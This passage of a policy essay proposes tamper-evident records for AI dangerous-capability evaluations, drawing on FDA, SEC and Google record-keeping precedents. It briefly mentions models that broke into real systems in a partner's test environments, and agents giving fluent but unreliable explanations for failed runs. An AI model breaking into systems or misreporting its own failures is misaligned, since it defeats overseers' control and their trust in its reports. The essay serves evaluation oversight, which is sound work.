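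It is usually better to repeat the test with a full record. At $3 per accelerator per hour, a six-hour test on eight accelerators costs $144 to repeat. When a repeat is too expensive, the upgraded record should show the date it was upgraded and list every other run of that test on that model.

A worrying result should count whatever the run's grade. If a light run finds that the model solves 16 tasks, the company should treat this as a warning immediately and shouldn't be able to dismiss it because Smith didn't fill in a form. A light run is poor evidence that a model is safe, because Smith could have picked it from many runs, but she had no obvious motive to pick one with a high score.

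### When AI agents launch the runs

Logging is less of a burden when an AI agent launches the runs. An agent fills in forms without reluctance and needs no training course, and the company can give it a working environment in which the signing library is the only one installed. Most of the evidence about reluctant users therefore doesn't apply to it.

The burden of reviewing grows instead. If an agent launches 500 runs overnight and Smith spends one minute on each, the review will take her more than eight hours. Frontier developers already have much more to review. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and at one minute each, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them.

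Reading a random sample is a poor substitute for reading every run. If 5 of the 500 overnight runs have problems and Smith reads 20 at random, she has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the 5. She should start with the runs that a safety decision will cite, then read those that stopped early or had their scores corrected.

A researcher can also approve an agent's work before it starts. One signed plan might allow the agent to make up to 500 runs with particular weights, tests and settings, and the tracking software could flag any run outside those limits. Each entry should name the version of the agent and the person who approved the plan. Auditors should give little weight to the agent's explanations for its failed runs, because it can easily produce a fluent one for each. They can rely more on the time of the crash and the number of tasks attempted, which the software records.

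### What a trial should measure

Nobody has published a trial of signed experiment records at an AI laboratory, so a developer should run one before requiring them of everyone. The trial shouldn't rely on volunteers, because of what happened at Indiana. A company with 12 evaluation teams could randomly assign six to start in January and six to start in April, then compare the two groups over the months before April.

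To measure the minutes added to each run, the software can time how long people spend on forms and how long runs wait for a signature. A few researchers could also keep a diary for a day to record interruptions that the software misses. The company should separate people's time from machine time and look at the worst cases as well as the average. An average of 18 seconds could mean that one run in a hundred adds half an hour of work for somebody and the rest add none.

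The trial should compare the overall failure rate in the two groups and count the failures that the signing software caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,800 runs in each group. It would need more in practice, because one faulty program can make a whole team's runs fail together.

The company should measure the share of runs recorded by matching job numbers in the scheduler against entries in the tracker. In the earlier example, 22 of 1,240 jobs had no run, so the share is 98.2% before anyone looks into the reasons. Counting active users would be much less informative. Foster and colleagues found that their notebook's statistics counted logging in as activity, so they couldn't tell who was writing anything down.

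Support requests will probably peak in the first weeks, so the trial should run for at least three months and report weekly figures. Indiana needed about one and a half staff to support 829 accounts. At that rate, a laboratory with 200 researchers would need about a third of one person's time. It should plan for more, because a researcher whose run has stalled needs help within minutes.

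## When sensitive work moves to untracked tools

If a company numbers, signs and keeps every tracked run, Smith can't tidy up the record afterwards. But if she expects the hacking test to produce an awkward entry, she can run it outside the official tracker, and the signatures won't reveal that she did.

Much untracked work is innocent. An old script may still send its results to a server the company replaced last year. A researcher in a hurry may try three tasks in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) because the official launcher is slow. But some people choose a tool because it keeps no record. An auditor can often guess the reason from which runs are missing. A broken script loses every run it makes, whatever the score, while the runs missing because someone was in a hurry are mostly short. If the missing runs are long tests of one dangerous capability in the two weeks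 before a release, somebody probably left them out on purpose.

| Where the work goes | Why somebody would choose it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook on the researcher's own machine | It starts at once and nobody else sees it | The file, and any requests in the model server's log |
| Spreadsheet | The researcher can copy in only the scores worth keeping | The spreadsheet, without settings or transcripts |
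| Second tracker | It draws the same charts, but the team can delete runs | The second tracker's own history |
| Contractor's environment | The company's recording rules may not apply there | The contractor's files and invoices |

### Why people would avoid a permanent record

There is little public evidence on how often AI researchers do this or why, so their motives are partly guesswork.

Fear of litigation is probably the strongest reason to move sensitive work to untracked tools. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal records through a process called discovery. If criminals used a model for hacking in November, a March entry showing that it had solved 16 hacking tasks would be obvious evidence against the developer. A permanent record adds to the developer's risk because the entry will still exist years later, and its signature makes it hard to dispute who wrote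 it and when.

People have a much more respectable reason to avoid tracked tools when the content is hazardous. A transcript from a biology test might contain usable instructions, so a careful researcher would want as few copies as possible. But for a safety record, the developer should put the transcript in storage that nobody can erase and keep a second copy elsewhere. Commercial secrets raise a similar problem, because a searchable history of every unreleased model would be valuable to a competitor, and anyone who broke into it would get years of results at once.

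Early results are often embarrassing because they are wrong. Smith's first run might show 41 solved tasks because the model could read the answers. She can add a correction, but the original figure stays in the record, and someone may quote it without the correction.

Some researchers dislike being watched. The record shows who ran what and when, so a manager could count each person's failed runs or see who stopped work at four. Because the record is permanent, a bad week in someone's first month could be considered in a promotion decision three years later. The company can promise not to use the record this way, but staff can't easily check whether it keeps that promise.

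### Unofficial tests in drug laboratories

The closest precedent for Smith's repeated hacking tests comes from drug factories. Before a factory releases a batch, its laboratory usually injects a sample into a high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) machine, which separates the ingredients and measures each one. Some laboratories made a "trial injection" first, which *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance* (Brennan, 2019) describes as a way to get an unofficial pass or fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers this practice never appropriate.

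The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) uses the phrase "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it gives the desired result. The document is non-binding guidance, but it explains binding rules:

- The laboratory should save its data after every injection, including aborted ones, and not just at the end of a set.
- It may disregard a result only with a documented scientific reason, and the original stays in the batch record.
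- The system's administrators should be independent of the people responsible for the records' content.
- Numbered, officially stamped notebooks help because they make unofficial notebooks and missing pages easy to spot.

A laboratory still has to check that the machine works, and the FDA expects it to use a standard solution for this. If it uses a real drug sample, that sample must come from a different batch than the one it is testing. AI developers could copy this rule. Smith could check her test's terminal with an older, released model, so she wouldn't need practice runs on checkpoint 41.

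FDA inspectors found unofficial tests in several ways. In a case reproduced in Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter Failure to Maintain Complete Data*, the machine's audit trail showed that somebody had permanently deleted an injection. An analyst then told the inspector that the laboratory routinely made more injections than it needed and deleted the undesirable ones. The company had used these results to decide which batches to release. Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter No Audit Trail Function Was Enabled* describes another company that kept data in a folder named "Test". Analysts could delete files there, and the company couldn't establish who had made the injections or when the files had disappeared. ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter for Canadian Drugmaker* reports that inspectors found torn quality records in the trash. Pink Sheet's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch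 Data* describes a case in which data from production equipment exposed false batch records.

The FDA responded with warning letters and, in the last case, an import alert, which lets it stop a company's products at the border. Warnings didn't always work. ECA Academy's *Unofficial HPLC Injections and Shared Common Login* reports that inspectors at Tender Corporation in 2019 cited problems similar to those found in 2016 and 2018. Labelling a test as informal doesn't exempt it from FDA scrutiny. According to ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter*, the FDA sent a Chinese manufacturer a letter in 2024 about in-house tests that had no audit trail and whose purpose the company couldn't adequately explain.

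The comparison with AI holds better for motive than for method. A drug laboratory applies a settled test to a batch that should meet a fixed specification, so it seldom has a good reason to repeat the test quietly. AI researchers are often still developing the test, so banning trial runs would stop useful work. They should have to count and keep those runs instead. The FDA can also inspect and copy the factory's electronic records, including those kept for other purposes, such as shipping. No American agency has comparable powers over AI evaluations.

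### Bankers' private messages

US law has long required financial firms to preserve their business communications. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found that many employees sent business messages from their own phones instead. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) covers the first large case. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, staff at JPMorgan's brokerage discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept none of these messages. Staff did not hide the practice within the firm, and the managers responsible for enforcing the rule broke it too.

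Such gaps can surface when a regulator requests documents for an unrelated investigation. At JonesTrading, a smaller broker, some of the missing texts fell within such a request from the SEC. JPMorgan had often responded to subpoenas without searching employees' personal devices, and acknowledged that this had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and sometimes permanently prevented it.

JPMorgan's brokerage paid the SEC $125 million. A second regulator's penalty brought the total to $200 million, according to Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025). The SEC then pursued the rest of the industry, and by the end of its 2024 financial year it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. On one day in August 2024, it settled with 26 firms for nearly $393 million. K&L Gates' *The SEC Is Not Done Bringing Enforcement Actions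 For Off-Channel Communications* (2024) notes that those firms had rules but no adequate system for checking whether staff, including supervisors, followed them.

The policy reversed after the change of government in 2025. The SEC (2026) now counts 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 financial year, and says the cases identified no direct investor harm and misallocated its resources. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, called the effort a "dragnet" in remarks quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Robust Pipeline of Rules Ahead* (2026). FTI Consulting's *SEC FY 2025 Results* found no such cases filed under Atkins. The SEC has still declined to soften earlier settlements (Holland & Knight, 2025). In November 2026 it told the White House that it might soon propose lighter record-keeping duties for investment advisers (Corso, *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, 2026).

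Radical Compliance replies that the cases were about accountability, not technicalities. The SEC's old and new positions may both be right on the facts, because a missing message can obstruct an investigation without directly costing an investor anything. But direct harm is a poor test for a record-keeping rule, since the missing record may be the only evidence of the harm. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it had to show that an unlogged hacking test had hurt somebody.

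AI developers have a much better chance of preventing untracked work than banks did, because a banker can send a message from any phone, while Smith can't test a frontier model without access to its weights or to a server running them. The record-keeping law is weaker for AI developers, though. Banks had a clear duty to keep these messages, but New York dropped its proposed duty to keep evaluation records.

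### Google's disappearing chats

Google let its employees turn off the history of an internal chat, and its system then deleted the messages within 24 hours. App developers, states and others suing Google discovered that messages were missing when they asked for its internal communications, according to the federal court ruling *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (Donato, 2023). About 360 employees were under a legal hold, an instruction to keep anything relevant to the case. Google could have turned on chat history for all of them. Instead, it left each employee to decide which chats to keep, according to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*.

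Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown any loss, given the many emails and other documents it had handed over. Edelman reproduces these arguments in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. Judge Donato rejected them and ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for that part of the case. Google had also claimed that it couldn't change the setting for individual employees, which the judge found untrue, according to Legal Dive.

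The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) later said that the trial testimony was even more troubling. It revealed a widespread understanding within Google that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation, and it showed that staff, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed legal privilege. This is the clearest evidence in the three precedents that fear of disclosure can lead people to keep sensitive work off the record.

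The consequences varied. The Justice Department claimed in a separate case that Google had kept deleting chats until 8 February 2023, long after it expected to be sued. The ABA Journal reported that the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled against Google on the main question in August 2024 but imposed no sanctions for the chats, because he didn't need them to decide the case. A company might conclude that losing embarrassing records is less risky than keeping them.

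Google's fault began with the litigation. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Donato says the company had been "perfectly free" to choose any retention period for its chats before then. The ruling would therefore do little about an AI developer that never records a hacking test and doesn't yet expect a lawsuit. A missing evaluation is also harder to replace than a missing chat, because a chat may reveal what somebody thought of a result, while an evaluation contains the result itself, and emails can't replace its transcripts.

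### Opening the weights only to recorded jobs

The most direct countermeasure uses the advantage AI developers have over banks. The system that stores the weights would release them only to jobs started by the official launcher, and the accelerators would run only those jobs. Smith's notebook could then no longer load checkpoint 41. To let her experiment freely, the launcher could open an interactive session and record which weights the session used, while the model server logged each request.

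This would prevent most casual gaps in the record, and it would prevent runs on rented machines unless someone had already copied the weights out. It wouldn't stop Smith from labelling a hacking test as training, so the company would still need to compare its compute records with the tracker. It also wouldn't cover models small enough to fit on a laptop, though these are less likely to be dangerous.

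The launcher's main drawbacks are delay and a new point of failure. If it adds two minutes to each of the team's 200 weekly runs, researchers wait nearly seven hours a week in total. If it fails, nobody can work unless it can queue entries locally. Staff will ask for exemptions, and some will deserve them, but sensitive work will then collect on the exempt machines. The company should record each exemption in the signed chain with an expiry date.

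### Keeping hazardous transcripts apart

A company can keep a hazardous transcript in restricted storage and put only its hash in the common record. An auditor can still check the file, while most employees never see the contents.

However, a hash can reveal a file's contents if they are short or predictable. For example, a restricted file might contain only the result of a biology test that covers one of 60 pathogens and has 50 tasks. With 51 possible scores, from 0 to 50, there are 60 × 51 = 3,060 possible results. Anyone who knows the format can hash all of them in under a second and see which one matches.

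The remedy is the same long random number that protects the score in a signed record. It is called a salt, and the software joins it to the data before hashing (the values here are invented):

```
plain:   SHA-256("pathogen 23, solved 6")              = 71c0e9...
salted:  SHA-256(a94f...e1 ‖ "pathogen 23, solved 6")  = d82b57...
```

Someone who guesses the right result still can't confirm it without the salt. A 32-byte salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. The company stores the salt beside the restricted file, and an auditor with permission to read both can recompute the hash. Each file needs its own salt, because identical results with the same salt would have the same hash.

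Long transcripts can need salts too. If the model answered every question with the same standard refusal, anyone with the list of questions could reconstruct the whole transcript and confirm the guess. A salt is also pointless if another entry leaks the secret, such as a run named "pathogen-23-synthesis".

Salting takes almost no computing. The company would pay mainly for people to approve access, vetted auditors, and a secure backup of the salts, because no one can check a file against its hash once the salt is lost. Restricting files also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice an alarming score, so the safety team should always have access. A developer could also restrict a transcript because it is embarrassing and call it hazardous, so an auditor should read a random sample of restricted files to see whether they deserve the label.

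### Setting an end date

Fixed retention periods would make a permanent record less frightening. The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?* reports that SIFMA, a trade group for Wall Street firms, wants to exclude trivial messages and keep client communications for three years. An AI developer could reasonably do something similar, deleting comments and the light records of abandoned models after three years but keeping full safety records for as long as the model is in service plus five years, the period in New York's original bill. The hashes take up so little space that the developer could keep them indefinitely.

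Software should delete the files on schedule, with no exceptions for individual results. Google's experience also suggests that the legal department needs one central switch to stop deletion as soon as the company expects a lawsuit. The schedule's main drawback is that it destroys evidence. If investigators learn in the fourth year that an abandoned model's weights had leaked, its transcripts will already have been deleted.

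### Protecting people who report bad results

Researchers would have less reason to hide a bad result if reporting it were safer than being caught hiding it. The SEC gave firms this incentive. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024) reports that Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty after it reported its own failures and improved its compliance, while 11 other firms paid $88.2 million in total. K&L Gates notes that three of the firms in the August settlements paid significantly less because they had reported themselves.

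An AI developer could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an untracked run before others discover it. Smith would then add the run late, with a note saying where it took place. The company could also exclude dangerous-capability scores from decisions about bonuses and promotions, so that a high score wouldn't count against the team that built the model. The FDA recommends anonymous reporting systems as one remedy for data problems, and requires companies to investigate suspected falsification fully, even when the information comes from an informal tip.

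The amnesty lets some people who broke the rules go unpunished. Smith might hide ten runs and report them only when she hears that an audit is coming, so the amnesty should cover a first late report and end when the company announces the audit. It also can't bind a court or a state attorney general, so it protects researchers from their managers more than it protects the company from lawsuits.

### Bringing in contractors

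Recording rules that covered only a company's in-house tests would encourage it to move awkward tests outside. The FDA avoids this by holding contract laboratories to the same standards. It told one laboratory that tested drugs for customers that its records lacked complete data from all its tests, including the methods, equipment and batches used (*Green Wave Analytical LLC*, 2022). It also rejected another contract laboratory's new procedure, partly because the procedure did not prohibit trial runs on sample material, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns Contract Testing Laboratory*.

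AI developers face this risk too, even when no one is deliberately avoiding the tracker. The six runs in which Anthropic first found that its models had broken into real systems all took place in a partner's test environments, and Anthropic's monitoring had missed some third-party evaluations. A contract could require the tester to send a signed entry at the start and end of every run. An independent tester may not want the developer to see its questions or unfinished results, so it could put salted hashes in these entries and send them to the auditor instead.

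The developer should provide the signing software or pay for it. Otherwise the rule might drive out the small independent testers whose work outsiders have most reason to trust. The developer should also give each contractor a separate login to the model server, which costs little and lets the auditor compare each contractor's requests with its entries.

### Better evidence or a cleaner history

People who favor strict recording expect it to produce better evidence. Researchers who know that a deletion will be visible have less reason to attempt one, and if they try anyway, the audit trail may reveal the attempt, as it did in the drug laboratory. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the SEC's penalties did make financial firms improve their record-keeping, despite Atkins's criticism.

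Sceptics expect outside review to make experiment records tidier but less truthful. If researchers know that outsiders may read everything, they will do the messy work elsewhere and record only the presentable version. Google's employees learned to discuss sensitive subjects off the record, and senior staff at JPMorgan ignored a record-keeping duty dating from the 1930s. Sceptics therefore think an auditor could learn more from a sloppy tracker that researchers trust than from a perfect one they avoid.

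The precedents can't settle the matter. The FDA's letters describe only the companies it caught, so they don't reveal how many others became more honest. The size of the SEC's penalties doesn't show how many conversations returned to official channels. A developer could get better evidence by looking for different results under the two theories:

| What to measure after strict recording starts | If the evidence is better | If the history is only cleaner |
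|---|---|---|
| Official scores against an outsider's repeats of the same tests | They agree on average | Official scores are lower |
| Crashed and abandoned runs per accelerator-hour | Steady or higher | Sharply lower |
| Accelerator time with no matching run | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Where alarming results first appear | In the tracker | In tips, leaks or lawsuits |

The repeated tests would be the most convincing, because changes in the other measures could have innocent explanations, such as crashes falling because the software improved. An outsider would pick 30 official results at random after the developer had anchored them, then repeat each test with the same weights and settings. Suppose each test uses 100 newly drawn tasks and the models' true success rate is 12%. If the developer reported the official scores honestly, the average gap between them and the repeats should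 be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

If researchers had instead run each test ten times and entered only the lowest score, the official average would be about 5 points too low, and the comparison would easily show the gap. Even picking the lower of two runs would produce a gap of about 1.8 points, slightly more than two standard errors. At $144 each, as in the earlier example, the 30 repeats would cost $4,320 in accelerator time.

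The outsider should do this both before and after strict recording starts, since the old records may have been biased too. If the gap shrinks, the rules are working, but if it grows, the company should find out what happens to people who report high scores before making the rules stricter.
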